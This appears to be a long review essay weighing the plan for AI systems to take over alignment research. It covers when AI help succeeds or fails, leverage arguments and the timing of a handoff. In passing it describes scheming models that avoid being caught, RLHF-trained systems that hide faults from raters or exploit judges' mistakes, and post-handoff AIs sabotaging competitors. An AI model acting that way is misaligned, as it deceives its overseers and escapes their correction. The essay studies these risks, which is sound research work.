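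The roadmap also includes work on scheming, which Greenblatt mostly leaves out of his Redwood Research essay. Developers can't simply observe a schemer, because it would try to avoid being caught, so researchers study other models and hope the results carry over. Greenblatt estimates, with low confidence, that half the expected value of this work comes from studying models that come to scheme without being directly instructed or trained to, including when researchers set up the process to make scheming likely. He attributes a third to looser analogies and a sixth to models that researchers train to act like schemers. One looser analogy is a model that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Like a schemer, it behaves differently depending on who seems to be watching.

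After the handoff, the AI systems would still have to stop competitors from building misaligned superintelligence. They might share an alignment method cheap enough for everyone to use, or stay ahead until competitors no longer pose a threat. Failing that, they might sabotage the competitors or persuade governments to regulate them.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that even if a company follows all this, misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome". Greenblatt's figure of over 90% is compatible with this because it applies only after a good start. If half of all attempts ended in takeover and nine in ten good starts succeeded, at most 56% of attempts could have started well. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect real companies to act much less reasonably than the plan requires, tending to raise capabilities too quickly and to put off a deliberate handoff in order to keep people involved.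 The handoff would then happen anyway, once people could no longer follow the work.

### Doubts about the basin

Greenblatt says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to reach and whether it exists, though he feels "pretty confident" that something like it does. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. Alignment could also remain so much harder to advance than capabilities that the tax never falls to a level the systems can manage, a problem that better work on the first generation would not fix.

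The idea depends on each generation judging the next one correctly. In the invented example, the better system had to recognise six of its ten flaws before it could leave them out. Making the next handoff go well is itself an open-ended task whose results people can't check. If AI systems make the honest but misleading safety assessments that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of, a generation could approve a worse successor in good faith, and that successor would then assess the generation after it.

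Greenblatt's systems would have some protection against this. They would be expected to keep reassessing how the handoff is going and to bring people back in if that seemed better than continuing. They could also run many lines of research in parallel and settle some disagreements by experiment. But these safeguards work only on problems the systems notice, and he accepts that they may not know how much effort to put into their own trustworthiness. They could put in too little and fall out of the basin, or so much that a competitor overtakes them.

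Researchers could try this on a small scale now by having a model improve the alignment of a slightly stronger one, having that one improve the next, and checking after every round whether known flaws are becoming rarer. Failure would be stronger evidence against the basin than success would be for it, because people could still check every model in the chain, and the real process has to work after they no longer can.

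If there is no basin, people could still hand over other tasks, but not the job of making later systems trustworthy. They would need a different goal, such as emulated human minds or a decades-long pause while people do the alignment research. Greenblatt expects both to be harder to achieve than a successful handoff.

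## The case for concentrating on worlds where AI assistance succeeds

Greenblatt and Larsen think misaligned AI may well take over even if a company follows their roadmap, but they still want companies to prepare for a handoff. Likewise, in the worked example, preparing for the handoff was the best first use of effort even though the plan had a 60% chance of failing. More generally, the leverage argument is that extra work changes the outcome most in success worlds, where AI assistance is timely, reliable and well resourced, so researchers should concentrate on those worlds even if they are unlikely.

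The argument has four premises, which come from several writers:

1. Scale: AI systems will do far more alignment research than people ever have, so the results people produce today will be a small share of the total.
2. Multiplication: work that makes AI research better, or available sooner, improves all of that much larger total.
3. Hopelessness elsewhere: if AI assistance fails, too few people have too little time, so extra work in failure worlds rarely changes the outcome.
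4. A reachable target: an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could also build an MVP.

### Scale

People in the field sometimes say that most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time", the short period when AI systems do most of the research, and that work done today is marginal. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, suspects that people say this mostly because they lack ideas, but admits that the reasoning has a certain logic.

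On Greenblatt's figures for a handoff, 2,000 AI copies working at 50 times human speed for five months would do about 42,000 researcher-years of work, and 200,000 copies would do about 4.2 million. If 1,000 people (an invented number) do alignment research for the next three years, they contribute 3,000 researcher-years, which is 7% of the total in the smaller case and less than 0.1% in the larger one. Companies would have to hire far more safety researchers to change this. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and at less than 1% at one of them.

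Adding up years like this assumes that all years of research are interchangeable. Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* lists several things that abundant AI labour would hardly speed up. An improvement to hardware or physical security can take months or years. An organisation may need as long to change its habits, especially if a start-up has to develop military discipline. A safety method that depends on a large training run may have to wait for management to release computing power that other teams also want. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post adds policy, very conceptual research, and work on hard problems that AI might be able to speed up after a few years of human effort.

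Much of this slow work is preparation for the handoff. A developer needs secure hardware, careful staff and reserved computing power to use AI researchers safely, so these exceptions are reasons to start preparing early. Conceptual research is a more serious exception. If AI systems are poor at it, people will have to do most of it, and 42,000 researcher-years of experiments won't make up for the shortfall.

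### Multiplication

A researcher can infer from scale alone only that her own results will be a small part of the total. How she should respond depends on how human and AI work combine. Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two models, both of which he calls highly simplified. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI systems do more, and alignment is solved if the total is large enough. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI systems that work like graduate students, and the main limit is how well people can direct them and judge their output. The better people understand the subject, the more they get out of every AI researcher.

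A small calculation shows how much the choice of model matters. Take 3,000 researcher-years from people (H) and 42,000 from AI systems (A). Nobody knows how much research alignment needs, so suppose that each doubling of the total adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance that it is enough. In the additive model, the total is

T = H + A = 45,000

and 10% more human research raises it by 300, or 0.67%. That is about a hundredth of a doubling, worth 0.07 percentage points. In the multiplicative model,

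T = c × H × A

where H now stands for the understanding people have built up and c is a constant that makes T start at the same 45,000. Here, 10% more human research raises the total by 10%, which is worth 1.03 points.

| Change | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more human research | 0.07 points | 1.03 points |
| 10% more AI research | 0.97 points | 1.03 points |

Human research is worth about fourteen times as much in the multiplicative model. This ratio depends on the assumption that understanding grows in proportion to the time people spend. If it grows only with the square root of that time, the 1.03 falls to about 0.5.

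The models hardly differ on the value of improving AI research. Even in the additive model, a method that makes AI systems 10% more productive is worth almost one point. Starting the same systems one month earlier, which gives them six months instead of five, is worth about 1.9 points. These gains are the main argument for handoff preparation, and they don't depend on the multiplicative model. The multiplicative model instead strengthens the case for human research that leaves people better able to judge what AI systems produce.

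Gietelink Oldenziel draws that conclusion himself and wants people to start now on very ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is unlikely to make obsolete. A commenter replies that someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem would do better to work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. The commenter doubts that a lack of human expertise will hold research back for long, and sees a more lasting obstacle in that developers will be afraid to use their strongest models. Better oversight would let them use stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe, and would help with everyone's problem, not only the commenter's.

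The reply is that nobody can say what "the same risk" means, because there is no scientific way to estimate the risk and experts' guesses about AI catastrophe range from 99% to 0.0001%. The commenter proposes a more modest standard, that the company's safety team be equally worried by both ways of using the models. A company could act on that standard, but it is only as good as the team's sense of what to worry about, so oversight methods still need people who understand the subject.

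Some informal evidence suggests that AI helps people more when they already understand the topic. Another commenter finds language models useful only for questions they can almost answer already, because otherwise they can't tell the right answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually come before it. The commenter suggests that AI multiplies competence, and that some people have negative competence on a topic, in which case more AI research would do them more harm. David Demitri Africa takes a similar view of funding. He argues that as AI makes projects cheap to carry out, the returns to senior researchers with good taste rise sharply, and he wants funders to stop paying for capacity to implement ideas. In his experience, AI can help think of ways to state a safety concern formally, but people still have to judge whether a formal statement captures the right concern.

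Anthropic thinks it may be within a couple of years of building models that could automate much of AI research and development. It sees reason to focus on aligning that generation because those models would take on the first important alignment projects that run without close human direction. If they are well aligned, it says, "our work gets much easier past that point."

Research time is also more valuable once good AI labour is available. In an earlier essay on using AI labour for safety, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but can't yet take over, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can slow down for only six months in total, they would get far more research done by slowing down in the sweet spot than before it. He doesn't consider this argument decisive, because an earlier pause might make a later one easier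 by giving governments and companies practice, and because people have good reason to distrust a company that races toward dangerous AI while promising to slow down at the last moment.

One objection to the premise is that companies will do most of this multiplying work anyway. They can't sell AI that does science or engineering unless someone can evaluate its output, and Carlsmith expects them to work hard on evaluation because the problem holds back valuable automation everywhere. An alignment researcher who works on it too may add little. In comments on his essay, Carlsmith says that once AI can do other sciences, he would be reasonably optimistic about automating the alignment research that resembles them, as long as the systems aren't scheming. But he warns that this wider automation could come too late if AI research accelerates rapidly, and it offers less help with conceptual research.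 Those are the two cases where an alignment researcher can expect her work to be multiplied without duplicating what companies would do for profit.

She could also start too soon. Carlsmith accepts that people might spend precious time getting weak systems to do a job that slightly better ones would do far more efficiently. Partly for this reason, he doesn't argue for any specific split between automating safety work and doing it directly. He is also a little worried that delegating work to AI could erode people's own understanding. In the multiplicative model, if delegation made AI research 10% more productive but left people understanding 10% less, the total would fall slightly. Carlsmith thinks the direct benefits probably outweigh this loss when systems behave broadly as intended. That is a judgement, and whether it holds depends on how much people still have to check.

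### Hopelessness elsewhere

The argument so far shows that handoff preparation is valuable. The case for concentrating on it also requires that the alternatives achieve little in failure worlds. The main reason to think so is Carlsmith's worry that people working without AI help would run out of time, which would put a failure world near the flat bottom of the S-shaped success curve. Even the plan's critics sometimes share this worry. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* calls having AI do people's "alignment homework" the second most foolish option, but adds that there seems to be no time for anything else.

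If this premise holds, the probability of success doesn't affect the comparison. If s is the probability of the success world, the weighted totals in the worked example become 2.0s for handoff preparation and 0.3s for independent human research. Preparation is then almost seven times as valuable whether s is 60% or 6%, and the 21% threshold no longer applies. Someone who accepts the premise can think the plan will almost certainly fail and still put nearly all her effort into it.

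Card players reason in a similar way. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the phrase "play to your outs" from Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can't win by limiting her losses, so she has to work out which draws would still let her win and plan for one of them, "even if it's quite unlikely." Ladish is writing about AI risk as a whole, in reply to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people who expect to lose should try to die with dignity. Ladish considers the two strategies identical but prefers his own phrase because it keeps people motivated.

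Other writers express the idea without the card-game metaphor. *Different senses of alignment by default* uses the term "affectable worlds" for "scenarios where our choices have the greatest impact on outcomes". Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* concentrates on "future worlds where our research matters", meaning worlds with a substantial risk of catastrophe. It expects AI development to have radically transformed these worlds.

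All of this advice is to work where effort can change the outcome, but those may not be the worlds where AI assistance succeeds. Ladish's examples of possible outs include governance strategies that would give people more time and weaken the race between developers. More time would help most in a world where AI assistance is late. Carlsmith also describes what he understands to be the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's leadership. On this view, the handoff plan can't work, because advanced AI can't safely and usefully help until there has been radical progress on alignment. Proponents of this view also think people need enhanced abilities to make that progress, which probably requires a sustained global pause.

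Ladish's warning against assuming that some clever but improbable scheme will work applies to both sides. A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI development could go well, so people may have to spend most of their time looking for real outs. He still thinks it is reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts seem unlikely to come together. That would justify preparing for a handoff if most good outcomes involve one.

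Carlsmith argues that people who would rely on pauses or human research alone carry a large burden of proof. If there is only a short pause, he thinks humanity's prospects depend largely on whether AI can safely do alignment research. Rejecting AI help now would mean giving up what he considers the most powerful and most dangerous tool available. This is a good reason not to abandon AI-assisted alignment, but it doesn't show that other work is useless. Carlsmith says capability restraint (deliberately holding back AI progress) remains extremely important even if AI-assisted alignment is viable.

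The premise is most convincing for a world in which AI-driven progress is fast, AI assistance is unreliable and nobody slows down. A thousand people with six months left probably can't do much. The premise is much weaker for an under-resourced world, where capable AI researchers already exist and a company could change the result by giving them more computing power. It is also weaker where a long pause is possible. Some preparation for success would also help in failure worlds. Carlsmith points out that if neither people nor an alignment MVP could solve the problem, AI research could still produce evidence of this and so help persuade developers to stop.

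### A reachable target

Even if the only worlds worth working on are those where AI assistance succeeds, preparing for one achieves nothing if people can't build the systems it requires. Carlsmith tries to ease this worry by arguing that an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would itself count as an MVP. Some weaker systems plausibly would too, and he assumes that these are no harder to align.

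But an MVP that is no harder to achieve than the final goal may still not be worth aiming for, because building it takes time. Suppose people would need 20 years to align a superintelligence by themselves, an MVP could do the same work in 2, and building the MVP doesn't bring them any closer to the final goal. If the MVP takes 6 years to build, the whole route takes 8 and saves 12. If it takes 18 years, it saves no time. If it takes 20, it is still no harder than the final goal, but people lose 2 years by building it.

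Carlsmith is aware of this gap and mentions folding laundry as a task that isn't worth building an AI for. He thinks getting AI help is a good bet when a task is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is significantly easier than doing the task. So his case for the MVP as the better target depends on it being much easier to build, which he believes but admits people can dispute. They could argue that almost all the difficulty of aligning superintelligence is already present in an MVP. He doubts this because he expects superintelligent abilities to create many new problems. He also notes that an MVP no better than top humans provides only extra speed, so it wouldn't help with a problem that human-level research can't solve in any amount of time.

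A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* gives a reason to think the MVP could contain most of the difficulty. Suppose the foundation Open Philanthropy holds an essay contest on what it gets wrong about AI risk, and its judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to write essays that please the judges. Training can often produce a system that solves a problem if people can check the solution. But it can't easily produce better judgement about alignment than the judges have, and the AI may instead find and exploit their mistakes. The commenter says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would face the same problem if it supplied the judges.

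Carlsmith proposes to get around this by automating alignment research in stages. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary experimental science, so developers could first automate the alignment research that resembles it. They could then use a huge amount of that research to test and improve ways of evaluating everything else, including conceptual work. For example, AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also does so on tasks they can't. This seems the most promising answer to the commenter, though people would still have to decide whether success in such experiments carries over to questions that no experiment settles. The systems would also have to become useful before they become able to take over, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear that there will be such a period or that it will last long enough to use.

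The comparison also leaves open who should do the work of getting to an MVP. Carlsmith suspects that many people who oppose automating alignment research accept AI help in principle. Even the older idea of a "seed AI", which improves itself while preserving its alignment, involved AI doing alignment research. He suspects these critics object to using AI that isn't aligned well enough, and think a workable MVP requires more progress by human researchers than its supporters are planning for. A researcher who agrees with the critics could accept the MVP as her target and still spend the next three years on the same alignment research she would have done without it. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* calls using minimally aligned AI for alignment research probably the closest thing to a plausible plan, but considers it too improvised to be better than "Plan B or Plan E".

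### If one premise is wrong

The worked example roughly shows how much each premise matters for the field as a whole. If the nth unit of either kind of work adds 1/n as much as the first, the best split gives each kind a share proportional to the weighted total for its first unit. The table shows the share for handoff preparation, and independent human research gets the rest.

| | 40% chance of the success world | 15% chance of the success world |
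|---|---|---|
| Extra work achieves nothing in failure worlds | 87% | 87% |
| Extra work helps in failure worlds, as in the original example | 63% | 45% |

If work in failure worlds isn't hopeless, handoff preparation still gets the larger share of effort at the original probabilities, but independent research gets more than a third. The split then also depends on how hard it is to build an MVP. If that difficulty lowers the chance of the success world to 15%, independent research gets slightly more than half. People who believe failure worlds are hopeless have no reason to change the split when they become more pessimistic about the plan, so they will often disagree with everyone else about whether bad news should change it.

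Dropping the other premises changes the gains within the success world. Suppose later models make most of today's preparation obsolete, so that it adds 0.5 points there instead of 2.0. With the original probabilities and some hope in failure worlds, preparation's share falls from 63% to about 41%. If AI labour is less plentiful or less useful than expected, research that people do themselves matters more. Raising the gain from independent research in the success world from 0.3 points to 1.0 reduces preparation's share to about 54%, even if preparation still adds 2.0 points.

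## The case for concentrating on worlds where AI assistance fails

Reasoning about leverage can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose success worlds would probably turn out well without extra work, and failure worlds would probably, but not certainly, turn out badly. Extra research then changes the outcome mostly in failure worlds, so researchers should concentrate on those even if they expect the companies' plan to work.

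### Where trial and error works

John Wentworth gave an early version of this argument in his 2022 post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. If people can do this with alignment, they will probably fix the problems they see and survive. AI is therefore most likely to kill everyone in worlds where trial and error fails, and Wentworth concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on those worlds.

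Trial and error could break down because AI abilities jump suddenly and the first very capable system has to be right without a second try, or because a system behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic causes are more robust. One is that people hide problems while trying to remove them. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors, so customers have the same trouble as before and nobody at the company sees it. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect, because it favours behaviour whose faults the raters overlook. Even a weak model with no intention to deceive can learn such behaviour.

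People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask a future language model for a cheap fusion generator, build it, find that it works perfectly and share the plans, without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator wouldn't prompt them to ask. Similarly, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became visible only after decades of widespread use.

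An AI adviser may not help with this. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the mixing is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little to tell which is right, even if they debate. He could make the powder himself, but he would be mixing explosives on instructions he doesn't understand, from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

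Wentworth's division differs slightly from the one between success and failure worlds. Companies will also use trial and error to develop AI systems that do research, so if problems stay hidden, that research is likely to be unreliable. But AI assistance could still fail where trial and error works well, because the systems arrive too late or a company never assigns them to alignment.

Wentworth's conclusion also requires that research can still make a difference where trial and error fails. Suppose both kinds of world are equally likely, and that without extra work the chance of a good outcome is 95% where trial and error works and 15% where it fails. On the S-shaped success curve, the same small improvement in log-odds would then raise the overall chance of a good outcome about 2.7 times as much where trial and error fails as where it works. If the chance where it fails is only 2%, the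 improvement helps about 2.4 times as much where trial and error works. At 5%, it helps equally in both. This comparison is generous to Wentworth because it assumes equal progress in both kinds of world, and researchers who can't tell whether their methods work will probably make less progress.

Some readers of the post objected that the division is too sharp. Research can make a hidden problem visible enough for people to work on it by trial and error, which is a large part of the case for interpretability. And although a company may get only one chance with the first AI able to take over, it can learn much from weaker systems beforehand. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds*, an October 2025 response to Wentworth, considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it is fully corrigible. It still says that trying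 to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

### Work that companies would do anyway

Companies already have commercial reasons to train AI systems to do research and to check their results, but they earn nothing from alignment methods that people would need only if that effort failed. An independent researcher may therefore add more by working on those methods.

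In the worked example, suppose again that the nth unit of either kind of work adds 1/n as much as the first. If companies will do nine units of handoff preparation, a researcher who does the tenth adds only 0.10 percentage points. If nobody is doing independent research, the first unit of independent research adds 0.595 percentage points. Independent research is the better choice when other people are doing more than roughly 1.7 times as much preparation as independent research, even though the probabilities of the worlds haven't changed.

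Carlsmith supports part of this argument in the comments on his essay, where he asks why, if the systems aren't scheming, alignment would be harder to automate than other sciences or capabilities research. General pessimism about how companies train AI doesn't answer this question, because it would apply to capabilities research too.

Conceptual research is the obvious candidate for an exception, but a commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work, for instance to notice that an experiment doesn't measure what scientists think it measures. If so, a company can't train a good AI scientist mainly on experimental results unless it gets lucky. That could help alignment, since a company would have to make its AI better at conceptual work to have a good product. But companies might also sell AI scientists with a weakness that customers don't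 notice.

Even if companies build AI that is good at alignment research, they may not use it for that. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they never moved enough AI labour from capabilities to safety. They have made no commitments about how much they will move, and competitors will be putting them under tremendous pressure when the time comes. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might have only 100 working on safety. Cotra thinks the plan could also fail because alignment is too difficult, but she considers that less likely.

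Carlsmith also treats a lack of time, computing power, money and staff as an "extremely serious" risk, and offers no solution beyond putting in the work. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* questions whether companies will follow through on their plans to use AI for alignment at all.

So companies may supply AI that could do alignment research and still leave most of that research undone. Cotra notes that much of safety research closely resembles machine-learning research, which companies have strong reasons to automate. The neglected task would then be getting companies to use that AI for safety. In her example, moving 1% of the AI labour to safety would add the equivalent of 1,000 people to the original 100. An independent researcher is unlikely to contribute as much by doing alignment research directly, so companies' neglect of safety doesn't automatically favour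 independent research.

Cotra instead plans around the prediction that AI will help, without counting on it, and suggests that in many cases people should specialise now in whatever AI will find hardest when the work is needed. Her example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against pandemics, which takes a long time however good AI becomes at designing them. In alignment, this approach would favour conceptual research if AI remains poor at it, whether or not a company could profit from the results.

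### Planning on convenient assumptions

A researcher who concentrates on success worlds has to assume that several things will go well. Yudkowsky, who considered humanity's chance of survival close to zero, warned against this kind of planning in the 2022 "death with dignity" post that Ladish replied to. He imagined someone with a doubtful scheme for saving the world who reasons that everyone will die if it fails, so people may as well act as if it will work.

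Yudkowsky answered that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Whenever they meet another unwelcome fact, they set it aside for the same reason, until they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to be the real one. He thought expected value could justify betting everything on an improbable assumption at most once, but in practice people don't keep count of how many they have made.

For example, a researcher might assume that good AI help arrives in time, that the systems aren't scheming, that people can judge their research, and that a company gives them enough resources. If each assumption has a 60% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is

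0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

The table applies this to the worked example. The middle columns show the weighted total for the first unit of each kind of work, in percentage points. The last column shows how many more points independent research would have to add than preparation does, in the average failure world, for the two to be equally valuable overall.

| Assumptions | Chance that all hold | Handoff preparation | Independent human research | Advantage needed in failure worlds |
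|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.34 | 0.50 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Handoff preparation has the higher total until the researcher adds the fourth assumption. If she looked only at the world where all her assumptions hold, she would see a gain of 2.0 points against 0.3 every time and miss the change in ranking.

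Ignoring failure worlds does no harm when leverage there is close to zero, as defenders of the practice usually argue. But the last column shows that leverage must be closer to zero with each added assumption. In the example, independent research adds about 0.44 points more than preparation in the average failure world. A researcher who ignores that advantage still chooses the right project after one assumption, but chooses the wrong one after four.

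If the assumptions tend to be true together, the combined probability could be higher, but Yudkowsky would expect most errors to be overestimates. He thought that in a field this untested, even a plan that seems certain to work in theory might have only about a 50% chance of working in practice. Four independent assumptions at 50% each would have about a 6% chance of all being true.

He also had a reason to keep working on the world as it appears to be. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out to be easier than anyone had predicted, and people who had faced their real situation were in a position to use the opportunity. A researcher can't choose that lucky surprise in advance, but she can do work that doesn't depend on a particular one, such as studying how goals form during training.

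This warning about planning also applies to failure worlds. Someone who prefers independent research may be assuming that governments will hold a long pause, that people can solve the problem in that time, and that developers will adopt the solution. If each assumption has a 60% chance of holding, all three hold only 22% of the time. She has to account for these assumptions when she estimates her leverage in failure worlds, just as someone preparing for a handoff has to account for the assumptions behind that plan.

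### How much can ordinary machine-learning research solve?

Many of these estimates depend on what alignment research requires. Yudkowsky and Wentworth both doubt that people can train AI to do research they don't know how to do, because they would reward the AI for repeating their own mistakes. Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, replies in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) that people only have to recognise good ways of forming beliefs. People could grade AI agents on how the agents respond to evidence and whether they notice important uncertainties. The graders should have no strong opinions on the questions they use, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment.

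Like Greenblatt, Clymer would test whether the agents can rediscover results kept out of their training data. He accepts that his method fails if the agents are scheming or mainly seek approval. He therefore thinks safety researchers should focus on detecting and avoiding such misalignment in AI about as capable as human experts. He considers this an empirical problem.

In the comments, an optimist argues that AI able to complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but with no interesting ideas of its own, could make safety work five to ten times faster if it were cheap and fast enough. A sceptic replies that this speedup would require more than 90% of the work to consist of such tasks, and that solving alignment requires a person to gain a deep understanding of intelligence and agency.

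The standard formula for partial speed-ups helps here. If AI does a fraction f of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times faster. If machine-learning tasks are half the work, even instant AI can only double the overall speed. If they are 90% of it and AI does them 20 times faster, the project becomes about 6.9 times faster. The sceptic's figure allows for the extra time people lose to communication and to correcting the AI's mistakes.

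The optimist doesn't accept that alignment requires a fixed amount of work. In the optimist's view, many experimental projects would each reduce the risk, for instance by making AI less likely to behave misleadingly when tested. Doing a huge amount of this research very well might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. This would require some conceptual work, but no deep understanding of intelligence.

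The sceptic asks why the optimist doesn't write out the plan and ask Open Philanthropy to spend a billion dollars on it now. The optimist replies that the work is hard to check and to scale up, and that much of it will be easier with more powerful AI to experiment on. After reading the optimist's draft notes, the sceptic accepts that much of the work can't start yet, but says that if it is hard to check, the optimist should worry about whether AI that people have to keep under control can do it.

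The sceptic also thinks a reduction to 5% can't be right, because the projects are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose ten projects each remove a fifth of the remaining risk. If they all work, they reduce a 50% risk to about 5.4%. But if there is a 30% chance that they all fail for the same reason, such as tests that don't carry over to more capable systems, the average risk is about 19%. This is still a large improvement, but most of the remaining danger is in the worlds where all ten fail.

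The sceptic instead wants research on how to build an AI for limited tasks in a way that people properly understand. People can do this research now, and the sceptic is baffled that almost everyone in this part of the field has given up on it. The sceptic thinks they gave up because they believe AI will do alignment research, without having thought that plan through in detail. If that is right, the expectation of AI help has made this kind of work more neglected.

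Ordinary methods have since done well on measurable problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure. The optimist's list presumably includes many such problems. The result is weaker evidence against the sceptic and Wentworth, who both worry most about failures that no benchmark measures.

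Another comment under Clymer's post challenges his hope that AI agents can keep one another aligned. The commenter expects trained agents to be neither schemers nor reliably aligned. They may not know what they want, or may want different things in different situations, and a large group of them may not move in the direction people intended. Clymer replies that human societies have similar faults and still tend to improve over time, and that AI agents could be better behaved than most people. The commenter thinks most groups of people who set out to solve alignment would eventually do something else, and that AI goals could go wrong in stranger ways than human ones. Benchmarks on today's models can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what large groups of agents would do over years of work.

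### Where the two leverage arguments part

People who accept the same formula can still concentrate on opposite worlds if they disagree about the estimates in this table.

| Estimate | Favours work on success worlds | Favours work on failure worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome in success worlds without extra work | Around 50% | Close to 100% |
| Chance of a good outcome in failure worlds without extra work | Close to zero | Low, but high enough for research to change it |
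| Handoff preparation that companies will do anyway | Little | Most of it |
| Chance that the assumptions behind AI assistance all hold | High | Low |

The last estimate matters only if extra work can achieve something in failure worlds. The others affect one another. For example, a researcher's confidence that ordinary machine-learning research can solve most of alignment is a reason to concentrate on success worlds only to the extent that she shares Cotra's doubts about what companies will do. If companies would do all of that research well without her, then on the optimist's figures only 5 percentage points of risk remain for her to reduce. If they would do none of it, there are another 45 points for her to reduce.

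## When AI assistance arrives too late

AI assistance with alignment research arrives too late if it becomes useful only after, or just before, AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Even systems that do excellent alignment research are little use if they arrive a week before AI that can take over. Lateness depends on the time between the two, so help that arrives in 2045, three years before the danger, would be more timely than help that arrives in 2028, in the same month as the danger.

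Suppose OpenAI misses its March 2028 target by ten years, and dangerous systems also arrive ten years later than expected. AI researchers would still have as long to work before the danger, so the companies' plan would be no worse off. But the 1,000 human researchers in the earlier calculation would have ten more years to work first, and would contribute 13,000 researcher-years instead of 3,000. If AI systems then added 42,000, the human share of the total would be about 24% instead of 7%. So slow AI progress makes human research more valuable even when AI help isn't late.

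A rough formula shows what can make help late. Suppose AI makes alignment research k times faster, and T is the time between this help becoming available and the danger arriving. Developers take a time d to put the help to use, and a share r of the resulting research applies to the system that turns out to be dangerous. The extra research that AI help provides in time is then

E = r(k − 1)(T − d)

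measured in years of work at the field's normal pace. If d is longer than T, the help adds nothing. The table uses invented numbers and changes one of them at a time.

| Case | Speed-up (k) | Time before danger (T) | Delay (d) | Share that applies (r) | Extra research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help in good time | 10 | 12 months | 3 months | 100% | 6.8 years |
| Takeoff too short | 10 | 4 months | 3 months | 100% | 0.8 years |
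| AI poor at safety work | 1.5 | 12 months | 3 months | 100% | 0.4 years |
| Danger from a new kind of AI | 10 | 12 months | 3 months | 10% | 0.7 years |
| Slow to use the help | 10 | 12 months | 10 months | 100% | 1.5 years |

### A takeoff too short to use

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the companies' plan needs a period of at least six months to a year in which AI transforms safety research but isn't yet uncontrollably powerful. If an AI passes some threshold and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, people probably won't notice in time. She thinks that going from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI could take about 12 months by default, which she considers too short to prepare fully.

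People also have to know that this period has begun. Companies publish benchmark results only when they release a model, so they could be using much stronger systems internally without outsiders knowing. If a takeoff lasts 12 months and safety researchers outside the company recognise it after nine, they have three months left, and the setup delay in the table would take up all three.

Cotra would like companies to report their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. She would also track the share of code changes that AI systems both write and review, because human review limits how fast development can go. She doubts that benchmark scores alone would lead anyone to raise the alarm, since models regularly reach the top of a benchmark and researchers then replace it with a harder one. A speedup in companies' discoveries would be a much clearer sign,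 but it would come very late.

### Good at AI development, poor at safety work

Even a long takeoff may not help if AI systems learn to improve AI before they learn to do anything else. Cotra calls this an unlucky ordering of capabilities. In her extreme example, the systems can make their successors learn more efficiently but can't do safety research, even the kind that closely resembles AI development. People could then know for six months or a year that superintelligence was coming and still have no useful help from AI.

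Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, objected that such narrow systems wouldn't be dangerous, because an AI needs broad abilities to take over, and those abilities should make it useful for safety too. Cotra replied by comparing the narrow systems to AlphaFold, which is very good at predicting how proteins fold but has no broader awareness. She said they might find, almost by blind search, a training method that quickly produces a far more general AI, in which case the abilities useful for safety would appear only when the dangerous ones did.

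The extreme case seems unlikely, because so much safety research consists of machine-learning experiments, and Cotra says AI already speeds up her friends who do this research. A milder version is easier to believe. *Automating AI Safety*, which grew out of a project that used 2025 models as coding agents for safety experiments, reports that the agents made small mistakes with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, such as using a function argument that some versions lack. With specialised interpretability software, they consistently misunderstood how the whole package worked. Newer models probably do better, but their training data still contains much less safety code than ordinary machine-learning code, which is the likely cause of the misunderstandings.

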